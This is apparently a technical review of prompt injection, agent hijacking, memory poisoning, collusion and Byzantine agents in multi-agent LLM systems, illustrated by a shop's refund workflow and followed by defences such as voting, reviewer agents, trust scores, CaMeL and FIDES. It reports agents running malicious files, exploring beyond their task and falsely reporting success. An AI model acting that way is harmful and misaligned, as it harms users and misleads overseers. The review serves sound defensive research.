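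By comparison, three older injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs in every case with a reported result. When a user directly asked for malicious code to run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried out the request. But it went along with the false error in 58 to 90% of runs, so its refusals of direct requests are weak evidence of how it behaves inside a group.

Triedman and colleagues seem to distinguish too sharply between hijacking and indirect injection when they present hijacking as a different kind of attack, on which existing injections fail. Under Siu and colleagues' narrower definition, the false error is itself an indirect injection, since the agents follow an unauthorized source and the result does not serve the user's task. Triedman and colleagues also compare a new text written for these systems with old templates, some of them well-known phrases that model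 developers had had time to train against. The comparison does show that an injection aimed at how agents coordinate can succeed where older wordings fail.

Round robin, in which the program fixes the order of the agents, gave no protection, presumably because the code-running agent still gets its turn with the false error already in its history. Success depended heavily on how the text arrived. When a single web page held both the false error and the malicious program, AutoGen's success rates fell to between 0 and 37%. When the page was a screenshot with no readable text, they ranged from 0 to 65%. In MetaGPT with GPT-4o, the attack worked in 90% of runs from the web but only 8% from a local file.

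These models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about a system built today. The researchers also left out purely conversational systems and frameworks that need a lot of configuration, so they did not test LangGraph. A group with no code-running agent could not start the attacker's program this way. The shop has no such agent, but it has a refund tool. An email that imitated a failed payment might lead the Planner to ask for the refund again, although nobody has tested this example.

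### When one agent refuses

In some of these runs, an agent refused or raised an alarm, but the system carried on. Triedman and colleagues describe an AutoGen run in which the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

In one CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created a harmless dummy file to practise on, noticed that this was not the file the user wanted, and then ran the attacker's file. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the malicious code and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator saw no warning and told the agent to run the code.

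The researchers do not count how often this happened, so these cases show that the weakness exists but not how common it is. An orchestrator can treat a refusal like any other failed step and try another agent or method. An application could instead have ordinary code stop the run after a refusal, but it would need a reliable way to recognise refusals, because one model writes a plain-text refusal and another interprets it.

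In one AutoGen run, the user asked for a description of a harmless file in the same directory as several attack files. After finishing the task, the agents explored the directory, found one of the attack files and ran it. Limiting the agents to the one file they needed would have prevented this.

### Harmful steps that look like part of the job

The false error works because it presents a harmful action as necessary for the user's task. Other experiments suggest that this kind of framing matters more than where the text comes from.

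In Lazer and colleagues' tests with the status report and secret file, agents opened the file only when the injected text claimed that a complete summary required it. Even a separator that made the attacker's text look like a new task failed. The results were identical whether the injection was in the user's request (experiment E1) or in a document the agent retrieved while handling a harmless request (E2).

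E1 and E2 give no success rates, but Mellafe Zuvic reports some from a companion benchmark. The benchmark compared a crude injection with one that presented the same dangerous action as part of the task.

| Model | Crude injection | Injection framed as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 46% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
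| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

These rates are the share of trials in which the model tried to carry out the unauthorized action. The test environment prevented any real harm. For the first three models, the increase is far too large to be chance. For Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, the increase in English might be chance, and in Spanish the framing lowered the rate. Mellafe Zuvic suggests that the model may be more robust in Spanish, or that the result was affected by the compressed version of the model and its text-based tool calls.

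A team that tests its agents only with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" may therefore wrongly conclude that they are safe. A better test for the shop would be an email that looks much like those from honest customers and gives a plausible business reason for an extra step, such as a second refund to correct an earlier one.

### Requests from another agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model will follow an instruction from another agent that it refuses from a user or a document. They used LangChain and LangGraph to build agents with access to a computer's command line, then tried to make them decode and start malware. The instruction came in the user's message, in hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent. In the last case, the agent that retrieved the document had no command line, so it had to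 pass the command to an agent that did.

In a test of 18 models, 17 ran malware when the user's message asked for it, 15 when the instruction came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. The three that resisted the instruction in the document, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, still followed the one from another agent. Whenever an attack through a document or another agent succeeded, the system also answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no sign that anything was wrong.

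The researchers tried six prompts on each model, up to three times each, and called a model vulnerable if a single run succeeded. The figure of 18 out of 18 is therefore not a success rate of 100%, since a model that refused 17 times and complied once would count. The success rates for individual prompts are more informative, and still high. The most effective prompt succeeded 78% of the time through a document and 100% through another agent.

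Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. That may be true, but the tests also differed in the receiving agent's role and in the text it received. Its only job was to execute the other agent's instructions, so refusing would have gone against its role. The original prompts used capital letters, false urgency and orders to ignore everything the model knew, whereas the first agent passed on only the command. A model may have found the command less suspicious without that pressure. Either way, the first agent had removed some of the signs that might have helped the next one recognise an attack.

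In a smaller test with three of the models, passing the request through a second agent blocked one attack but not another. The agents' only tool checked whether another computer responds, and the attacker tried to add a command to that computer's address. This worked when the text came from the user or a document, but failed when it came through another agent, because the receiving agent kept only the address. When the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that can start other programs, all three models ran the attacker's command, even when it came through another agent. Passing a request along can filter out an attack if the receiving agent's job is narrow, but not if its tool can do much more than the job requires. It would be more reliable for the tool's own code to reject anything that is not an address.

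In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a group of six agents that analysed financial documents, using 14 methods with 50 texts each. Injections in tool results succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 31% for injections in messages between agents. Attempts to make the orchestrator send tasks to the wrong agent succeeded 32% of the time. They counted an attempt as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role, a much broader criterion than running malware.

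These rates are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and for each method they report only the highest rate among the three. They also revised failed texts until the texts got past the agents' instructions. Their results cast doubt on whether a message from another agent is always the most effective route, though they do not really contradict those of Lupinacci and colleagues, who counted vulnerable models instead of successful attempts.

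### Prompts that copy themselves

Earlier research focused on injections that spread between agents. As Triedman and colleagues recount, Lee and Tiwari described "prompt infection" in 2024. The injected text tells each agent to copy it into its output, which passes it to the next agent. Groups of agents running on GPT-4o took harmful actions, such as leaking data or producing scams and malware, over 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues sent a similar text through a simulated company's email system, where each mailbox had a language-model assistant. The text spread and extracted confidential data. How well this worked depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old emails.

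Most later attacks do not rely on this copying. Only one agent has to report the false error, and in the job-applicant example the orchestrator passed the injected text to the next agent as part of its normal work. Lupinacci and colleagues point out that the spread in Lee and Tiwari's experiments depended partly on the outside environment, not only on direct messages between agents. They set out to test direct messages alone.

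In a group chat, an attacker gains little from copying the injection, because the framework already sends every message to every agent. Copying is more useful where agents pass on only summaries or write to agents in other organizations. If the shop's Reader also answered emails, its replies could carry a copied injection to the customers' own assistants and affect people who never dealt with the attacker.

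### How much depends on the framework?

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) compared AutoGen and CrewAI by building the same university information system in both, with seven specialized agents. They tried 13 attack scenarios on five models in each framework, for a total of 130 cases. The agents rejected 52.3% of the attacks in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI. The researchers attribute the difference largely to the frameworks' architecture. In their view, the models have more opportunities to notice an attack in AutoGen because an agent must explicitly decide to hand over a conversation and passes on its full history.

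The study's design cannot support that explanation. The AutoGen version used handoffs between agents and the CrewAI version used a central manager, although AutoGen also has central orchestrators. The study therefore compared two coordination patterns as much as two frameworks. Each combination of scenario, model and framework also ran only once, so the study cannot show how much the results would vary between runs.

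The scenarios raise further doubts. In most of them, the user asked directly for something improper, such as the agents' instructions or the names of their colleagues. One scenario was a legitimate request for a student's data, which the researchers included as a baseline but counted with the attacks. In two cases, the model Grok 2 invented an answer without carrying out the attack, and the researchers seem to have counted these as successes too. Only one scenario tested indirect injection, using instructions hidden in a news item. The injection succeeded against one of the five models in AutoGen and two of the five in CrewAI, a difference of one run.

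Triedman and colleagues' results for AutoGen allow a cleaner comparison, because the three groups had the same agents and faced the same attack. Changing the orchestrator but keeping the model altered the success rate by 12 to 27 percentage points, while the gap between the most and least vulnerable models under the same orchestrator was 40 to 60 points. In these tests, the choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of orchestrator. Comparing AutoGen with CrewAI in the same study is harder, because the researchers changed the instructions on the web page to suit each framework.

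More capable models were not always safer in that study. Triedman and colleagues varied the models of CrewAI's orchestrator and its other agents separately. Attacks through a local file succeeded 68 or 70% of the time with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, depending on the other agents' model, but only 30 or 48% of the time with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A hijack succeeds only if the orchestrator carries out several steps in the right order, and a weaker model may fail to complete them. Attacks through web pages did not follow this pattern. They succeeded less often when the orchestrator and the other agents used different models than when all used the same one, whichever model it was, and the paper does not explain why.

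### How vulnerable are newer models?

The broadest recent comparison, Mellafe Zuvic's 27-model sweep, points in the other direction. The average attempt rate was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models, of the kind companies use for high-volume work, and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, though individual models varied widely around these averages. All the injections presented the harmful action as part of the task.

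| Model | Group | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Cheaper | 100% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Cheaper | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cheaper | 98% |
| GLM-5.2 | Flagship | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Flagship | 0% |

Both groups had models with high rates, and the source gives no confidence interval for the difference between the averages. Cheaper models also differ from flagships in ways other than price, such as age, size and developer, so the sweep does not show which difference makes a model resistant. The rate covers only what a model attempts, and whether the attempt succeeds depends on the checks around the model, which the sweep deliberately left out.

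The table also helps interpret the results of Lazer and colleagues, whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. That model tried to carry out the unauthorized action in every trial of the sweep, so a framework that lets an attack through with it might well seem safer with Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any change to the framework's code. AutoGen's agent never opened the secret file in E1 and E2, but that could be due to the researchers' set-up rather than anything AutoGen guarantees.

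In a group of agents, the developer can choose a model for each role. The shop's Reader reads whatever strangers send, so judging by the sweep's figures, using a small model there to save money could be a mistake, even though the Reader only summarises emails and a small model can do that well. A flagship model in the Planner would not fully compensate, because the Planner receives the Reader's summary and not the original email.

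Peters-Gill and colleagues provide one of the few measurements of attacks on whole groups of agents running on newer models. They extended AgentDojo to groups of agents to create MultiAgentDojo, and tested five models of varying ability from different developers. Without their defence, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time. This is much lower than the rates from 2025, but the tasks, attacks and definitions of success all differ, so the decrease does not measure how much models have improved.

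A rate of 12.9% is also less reassuring for a system that anyone can email. If each attempt succeeded with probability $p$ independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.129$ and 20 emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94% if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, since a model that resists a text once will often resist it again, so 20 copies of the same email would have a much lower chance. But an attacker can change the wording each time and keep whatever works.

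All these rates come from attacks that succeed or fail within a short test. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. If the Reader stored an injected sentence in its memory and another agent acted on it a week later, these tests would miss the attack.

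## What can one malicious agent do to the others?

A malicious agent without a refund tool can still cause a wrong refund by giving other agents false information. Suppose the shop's Planner asks a courier company's agent whether order 4417 arrived damaged, and that agent falsely says it did. The refund then goes to the right customer, for an amount she paid, and every permission check passes. Votes, reviewer agents and trust scores can help against false reports only if they use evidence that the malicious agent does not control.

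### Hostile operators and tampered models

If a customer's email hijacks the Reader, the cause is a piece of text. The shop can filter its inbox, and the Reader works normally again once the email is out of its input, unless the Reader has saved something to memory.

Other agents are malicious from the start. The operator may be hostile, like a dispatcher at the courier company who instructs the agent to confirm damage for his friends' orders. An honest operator may also unknowingly run a tampered model or tool. For example, somebody may have trained the model to confirm damage whenever the order notes contain a certain phrase, or altered the tool that looks up delivery records.

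Either way, the false reports can continue indefinitely, because every new conversation starts with the same instructions, model and tools. A hostile operator can also adapt by seeing which reports the shop accepts, rewording the ones it questions, and lying only about the few orders where it earns him money. A tampered model may not adapt by itself, but if it gives false reports only after a trigger phrase, it will pass any test that leaves the phrase out.

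As with the hijacked Reader, authentication detects neither problem, because the courier's agent has a genuine key, certificate and signed Agent Card. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that each organization sign a record of what its agents do, but notes that a signature only commits the signer to the record's accuracy and does not prove that an action happened. A signed record could help the shop recover its money from the courier, but only after the shop has discovered the fraud.

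In distributed computing, a component that may send anything has a "Byzantine" fault. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) separates faulty agents, which make mistakes, from adversarial ones, which choose their errors deliberately. Many experiments use random or prearranged errors, so they probably understate what a determined adversary could do.

### False results, false advertising and collusion

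The simplest method is to report a false result, such as the invented damage. Leaving out a fact may be harder to notice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted messages between AutoGen agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. When a message was well formed but lacked required evidence, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of trouble. That was true of 26.3% of failures from messages with altered content and at most 2.3% from messages that never arrived. The researchers removed the evidence in transit, but a courier's agent that left out the customer's signature for an undamaged parcel would produce much the same message.

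A malicious agent can also attract work by exaggerating its abilities in its Agent Card. If the Planner picks it to assess damage, the agent receives the shop's data and controls the answer.

Some attackers have goals other than producing a false answer. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) uses meeting-scheduling experiments to test whether faulty agents can stall the others, steer them towards a particular time or use the conversation to stalk somebody.

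Agents can also collude. If the courier's agent confirms the damage and a repair company's agent estimates its cost, the Planner seems to have two independent sources, but one fraudster could control both. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which agents colluded through steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text. Such collusion can arise unintentionally, when training rewards the wrong behaviour. The review does not report how common it is. A filter that judges each message separately would probably miss the collusion, since every message can look harmless.

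### False claims in shared memory

A false claim can outlast the conversation with the agent that made it. Lazer and colleagues measured this in two of their twelve experiments, E9 and E10. In E9, they inserted invented claims into the conversation history and presented them as a recap, a handoff, an emergency notice or a report on a past incident. In E10, they put 72 false records alongside 84 genuine ones in a long-term memory that the agents searched. The attack success rate was the share of answers that reproduced the false claim.

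| Framework | E9: false claim repeated | E9: clean accuracy | E10: false claim repeated | E10: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 78.0% | 87.5% | 47.6% | 28.7% |
| LangGraph | 92.6% | 90.7% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| AutoGen | 92.8% | 90.3% | 48.3% | 31.5% |
| OpenClaw | 66.9% | 61.3% | 45.1% | 24.1% |

In E9, no framework produced the false claims unless the researchers had inserted them. Once in the history, the claims persisted over three consecutive questions. The two frameworks that repeated them most often both had a review step. LangGraph's workflow drafted an answer and then verified it, and AutoGen's had one agent respond and another criticise. The review presumably failed because it checked the answer against the same poisoned history. OpenClaw repeated the claims least often, but it also had the lowest accuracy without poisoning, so its result may partly reflect worse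 answers in general.

E10 is harder to interpret because the agents used their memory poorly even without an attack, with clean accuracy between 24.1 and 33.3%. The attack success rates are therefore weak evidence about a memory that works well. The search returned a false record 82.3% of the time in every framework, so the agents repeated the claim in roughly 55 to 60% of the cases in which they received it. The results of both experiments are also somewhat uncertain because the scoring measured how similar an answer was to the false claim, so an answer that mentioned the claim only to question it might have counted as a success.

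Neither attack breaks an access rule. An agent with permission to write to the memory can write something false, and the other agents are allowed to read it. Access control restricts who can write an entry but cannot check whether the entry is true.

Lazer and colleagues planted the claims themselves, so their results show what happens once a false claim is in memory, not how easily a malicious agent can put it there. It could be very easy in the shop if the Planner saves the courier's reports in notes that all the agents share. One false report that "all parcels sent on 3 October arrived damaged" could then support dozens of refunds. The shop should store the author and source of every entry, so that it can delete all entries from an agent it no longer trusts.

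### Does the arrangement of the agents matter?

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing multi-agent systems. They created faults in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it does its usual job but introduces inconspicuous errors. AutoInject inserts errors into the agent's messages, by default in 20% of the lines or sentences of each message. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and the other agents were not told that one was faulty.

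Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents exchange messages as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent is above the others. The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. However, the paper's conclusion gives hierarchical drops of 12.1% and 9.2% without explaining how they fit with the 5.5%. Performance fell most in code generation (22.6%) and least in translation (4.7%).

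Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical systems, but the benefit may have come from having several agents work on the same subtask, so that the agent above them could compare their answers, rather than from hierarchy itself. The faulty agent was always one of these workers. In a separate test of the flat system Camel and the linear system MetaGPT, faults in the agent that hands out tasks did more harm than faults in the agent that does the work. MetaGPT, for example, solved 22.0% of programming problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. By the same reasoning, a hostile Planner would be more dangerous to the shop than a hostile Reader.

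Zhou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite ranking, but they use the labels differently. Under communication faults, their flat system completed 53.0% of tasks, against 3.3% for the sequential system and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Their hierarchical system had a supervisor and only one worker, so the supervisor had no second answer to compare. Their flat system was a chain with an extra direct path from the worker to the deciding agent, and the faults did not affect this path. Nearly all the flat system's advantage appeared when faults hit the last handoff of evidence, because the extra path supplied what was missing.

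In both studies, the system that did best had a second source of the information it needed. Zhou and colleagues' extra path carried the same worker's evidence, which helps if a message is lost or altered on the way, but a malicious worker's false report would arrive by both routes. Protecting against a malicious worker requires evidence from another agent, as in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems.

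In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced selected agents' answers with biased ones in three prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would return to hospital. Decisions changed most when agents were connected in chains or cycles, and less in networks where agents had many connections. In a star, a biased answer from the centre had more effect than one from the edge. Changes in individual agents' decisions often disappeared when the system combined those decisions into a final answer. The effect also depended on the model, and some models moved away from the injected bias.

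Combining answers can go wrong when the outnumbered agent is right. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tests whether information survives as it passes through several agents, and finds that how the agents are arranged explains 7 to 40% of the variation. Agents that merge reports from several others tend to drop a constraint that only a minority of the reports contain. A linear chain does not have this particular bottleneck. If one of the shop's agents warned that the courier had also reported a successful delivery, a merging agent might leave the warning out.

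Hagag and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents is safest in every setting. Their attacker was a malicious user, not a malicious agent. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of 100 harmful tasks in a web browser. When an orchestrator divided the tasks between two specialists, the system completed 38%, apparently because each specialist received a request that looked harmless by itself. When an orchestrator gave a single executor one step at a time, the system completed 3%. These results suggest that a hostile Planner could split a fraud into innocent-looking requests in whichever way worked best, although the study did not test this.

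### Five agents vote on a refund

Suppose the shop has five agents judge every refund request, and each of them wrongly approves 10% of the requests it should refuse. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three approve a bad request is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{5-k} \approx 0.0086.$$

Voting would thus reduce wrong approvals from 10% to about 0.9%. But a malicious voter always approves the fraudster's request, so fewer honest agents have to be wrong for it to pass.

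| The five voters | Chance of approving a bad request |
|---|---|
| Five honest agents with independent errors | 0.9% |
| One malicious agent and four honest ones with independent errors | 5.2% |
| Two malicious agents and three honest ones with independent errors | 27.1% |
| Three or more malicious agents | 100% |
| Five honest agents that share one model and fail on the same requests | 10% |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary systems, since Huang and colleagues note that most multi-agent systems use the same model for all their agents. If a request fools that model, all five agents approve it, and the unanimous vote makes a wrong decision look especially safe. Once a fraudster finds a wording that fools the model, he can reuse it instead of sending random requests, and the chance of approval may approach 100%. In practice, agents on one model will make some independent errors,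 because their instructions differ and the output is partly random, so the true figure usually lies between the two extremes.

Using models from different developers should make the agents' errors less alike. It does not help if all five agents rely on the same false report from the courier, because even excellent models would then have good reason to approve. The agents need different evidence, such as a photograph of the parcel or the courier's scan at the customer's door.

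The shop must also protect the vote. Each agent should vote before it receives the others' answers, because Chataigner and colleagues found that one biased answer can change later ones. The shop should also count only one vote per organization. Otherwise, a hostile operator could win by registering three agents (a Sybil attack). Preventing this attack depends on authenticated identities.

### Reviewer agents

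A reviewer agent can catch errors that a vote would miss if it has something reliable to check the work against. Huang and colleagues tested two forms of review on Self-collaboration, a chain of agents that analyse, write and test code. The "Challenger" adds a line to every agent's instructions allowing the agent to challenge what it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects errors.

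Without faults, the chain solved 76.2% of programming problems. AutoTransform reduced this to 43.3%. The Challenger brought it back to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4% and both together to 75.0%, which recovers 96.4% of the loss. The faulty agent does not control the problem description, so the reviewers could check the code against it. The verifier and critic in E9 had only the poisoned history, and their systems repeated the false claims more than 92% of the time.

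A reviewer can also trust a statement about the work more than the work itself. In all six systems that Huang and colleagues tested, a comment claiming that a bug had been fixed could lead the agents to accept code that still contained it. Visible errors sometimes improved the result, however, because they prompted another agent to request a correction that also fixed older mistakes. A malicious agent is therefore most effective when it introduces a few inconspicuous errors and adds a reassuring comment.

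The Inspector creates a risk of its own, because whoever controls it can rewrite every message in the conversation. The shop should therefore run it separately from any agent that outsiders operate.

### Trust scores

A trust score estimates how reliable each message is, and a record of past scores can identify an agent that often sends bad ones. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, developed a score called A-Trust. It uses a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the model's processing. For a message $M$ of $|M|$ tokens (words or parts of words), the attention of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

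$$Attn^{l,h}(M) = \prod_{i=1}^{|M|}\left(\alpha_i^{l,h}\right)^{1/|M|},$$

where $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that the last token gives to token $i$ of the message. A head is one of several attention mechanisms that work in parallel in each layer. He and colleagues average each head's result over all layers and feed these averages to six simple classifiers. Each classifier estimates the probability of one kind of defect: factual error, inconsistency, irrelevance, bias, poor clarity or poor writing. If any estimate exceeds its threshold, the system removes the message.

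In tests on groups of agents running Llama 3.1 8B, with four kinds of attack and four sets of tasks, A-Trust detected 77 to 90% of malicious messages. It wrongly flagged 7 to 10% of messages from tasks that the agents had solved correctly. A model asked directly to rate the messages detected only 50 to 68% of the malicious ones.

One attack alters messages to make the whole system refuse its task. On physics questions, in a group where every agent could talk to every other, A-Trust reduced this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%. For the other three attacks, He and colleagues report the system's error rate as the success rate, so it has to be compared with the error rate without an attack. On the same questions, for example, AutoTransform raised the error rate from 39.6% to 68.3% without A-Trust, and from 42.6% to 47.9% with it. A-Trust therefore prevented most of the errors the attack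 caused, but it raised the error rate by three percentage points when there was no attack.

He and colleagues also used the scores to remove any agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 tasks were suspicious. This rule caught every malicious agent and removed no honest ones. But the attackers in these tests misbehaved persistently, which a careful operator would avoid. If the courier's agent sent one false report in ten, A-Trust would flag roughly 16% of its messages, far below the limit. He and colleagues argue that their system would also expose an agent that behaves well at first, but they did not test one.

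The factual score is the weakest of the six. At the chosen threshold, it caught 91% of factual errors but wrongly flagged 33% of messages that had none. For uncertain cases, the system therefore has another model check the claim with a web search. A search can help check the answer to a physics question, but it can't confirm whether order 4417 arrived damaged. The courier's false report could be clear, relevant and consistent, so a trust score could miss it.

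If a system lets agents rate one another, a malicious agent with permission to submit ratings can praise its accomplices and falsely report honest agents. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because it confirms only who submitted each rating. A-Trust avoids the problem by having one model score all the messages, but everyone then has to trust whoever runs that model.

### What the frameworks supply

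Mainstream frameworks do not appear to protect agents from malicious peers by default. Lazer and colleagues' comparison of LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw lists routing checks, tool restrictions and supervisory checks among their mechanisms, but no voting rule or trust score. CrewAI's hierarchical manager comes closest to a built-in reviewer because it reviews the other agents' results, but it is also a model and may have no independent evidence to check them against.

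A developer can build a vote or a reviewer in any of these frameworks. Ordinary code should count the votes and take each voter's name from the framework's source field. For a damage claim, the shop could have code release the money only after finding both the courier's report and a record of the returned parcel, so that a false report from the courier's agent would not be enough.

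## Which defences against injection hold up, and where do they run?

Some defences rely on a model to recognise or resist injected text, while others restrict what the system can do even if a model obeys the injected text. Defences that rely on a model are easy to add and can stop nearly every attack in a test, but they can't guarantee that the next attack will fail. Restrictions on the system can guarantee, for example, that text from an email never determines which account receives a refund, but they also block some legitimate work, and most of them are still research code.

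### Marking text and training models to rank instructions

The easiest defence is to mark the untrusted text. A developer can put the customer's email between delimiters or add a tag that gives its source. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe two variants. Spotlighting marks or encodes the text to make its origin clearer to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the trusted task after it. These methods change only the model's input, so they work with any framework. But a tag, like a sender's name in a group chat, is only more text to the model and may not affect what the model does.

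Model developers can also train a model to rank instructions from the application and the user above any in an email or web page. This works only if each piece of text arrives with the right rank. If the Planner copied an injected sentence into its request to the Payments agent, that sentence would rank as high as the rest of the request.

Some newer models resist injections very well in tests. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents in MultiAgentDojo with no defence beyond the model itself, 36.1% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result is still compatible with up to 0.4% of hostile emails succeeding. The researchers also warn that it may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, because attackers in a large public competition got past every frontier model tested. Claude Fable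 5 also often refused harmless tasks, although the paper's count of 52 refusals in 97 tasks is hard to reconcile with the 69.1% of tasks the model completed.

### Filters and guardrails

A filter inspects or changes text before the agent reads it. DataFilter uses a separately trained model that receives both the user's instruction and the untrusted text, removes hostile instructions and tries to keep what the task needs. Other methods repeatedly rewrite or mask suspicious passages. PromptArmor, one of the defences in *ToolFence*'s comparison, is a guardrail that checks untrusted content without any special training. Developers can add such checks through the guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the protection depends on the check they add.

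Filters often lack the context they need. Siu and colleagues note that an instruction to delete a file can be routine cleanup or an attack, depending on who gave it and why. A filter that checks only the wording must either block the legitimate instruction or let the malicious one through. The shop's refund requests pose the same problem.

Another approach filters the tools instead of the text. Before a task starts, a model decides which tools the task requires, and the program removes the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that this Tool Filter reduced successful injections from 152 to 20 in tests on GPT-4o. The filter would help the shop less, because the Payments agent needs its refund tool for honest refunds, and a fraudster wants to use the same tool.

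In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attackers had defeated many published defences by adapting to each one. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends assuming that an injection can make an agent do anything a user could ask of it. On that assumption, a filter is still worth having because it reduces how many attacks reach other controls, but the shop should not treat it as a reason to give an agent more access.

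### CaMeL: a plan that the email cannot change

Suppose a clerk asks the system to refund order 4417 and to summarise the customer's complaint in the refund's note. An ordinary agent would read the email before choosing its next step. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the possible steps before any model reads the email. It develops an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the "dual LLM" pattern, which gives two models different access. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the process:

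1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables, without showing their contents to the planning model.
3. When the program needs something from free text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a summary.
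4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the developer's policies on the tags of the arguments. It makes the call only if the policies permit it.

For the clerk's request, the program might look like this:

```python
record = look_up_order(4417)
email = read_email(case=881)
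note = quarantined_model("Summarise the complaint.", email)
refund(order=4417, account=record.payer,
       amount=record.owed, note=note)
```

An injection in the email may take over the quarantined model, but it can then change only the contents of `note`. It cannot add a second refund because the program contains only one.

Separating the models is not enough without the tags. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a program that uses private notes to answer an email. An injection in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its answer, and the program sends the answer as planned. With tags, the answer is marked private because the notes were, so a policy can stop the program from sending it. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts the sender's address from an email. The address is still tagged as untrusted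 when it reaches the reply's "to" field, where a policy can check it.

CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of this kind of dependence. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe this gap, which *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies. Suppose a program starts with the payer's account and switches to a second account only if the email asks for it. Even when the program does not switch, its choice of account depends on the email, but the interpreter may still tag the account as trusted.

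CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *CapLite* (2026) compares several defences on small models. In its tests, CaMeL used 93.7 thousand tokens per task, against 28.0 thousand for an undefended agent, and let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. DRIFT, IPIGuard and Progent completed more tasks under attack than CaMeL but let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks respectively. CapLite itself, which avoids relying on security rules written by a model, let none through, used 17.1 thousand tokens per task and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. These figures come from CapLite's own developers, and small models are probably worse than large ones at writing the programs that CaMeL needs.

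### FIDES: labels in an ordinary agent loop

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, uses information-flow control, which labels data and limits where data with each label may go. Unlike CaMeL, which needs a complete program in advance, FIDES lets the model choose its next step after each tool result.

Every piece of data has an integrity label $I$, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label $R$, which is the set of people who may read it. If data $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, then

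$$I(z) = \text{trusted} \iff I(x) = I(y) = \text{trusted}, \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

Because FIDES cannot determine precisely which parts of a model's input influenced its output, it treats the output as derived from all of them. Once an agent has read an untrusted email, FIDES therefore treats everything the agent writes as untrusted, including its next tool call.

FIDES hides untrusted results from the model to keep the agent useful. The model receives a variable name instead of the email's text, and it can pass that variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. If the text itself enters the model's conversation, the whole conversation becomes untrusted. FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answering "yes" or "no", or to choosing from a fixed list. The answer is still untrusted, but it carries so little information that a policy may accept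 it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with and without policy checks before tool calls. The percentages below are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
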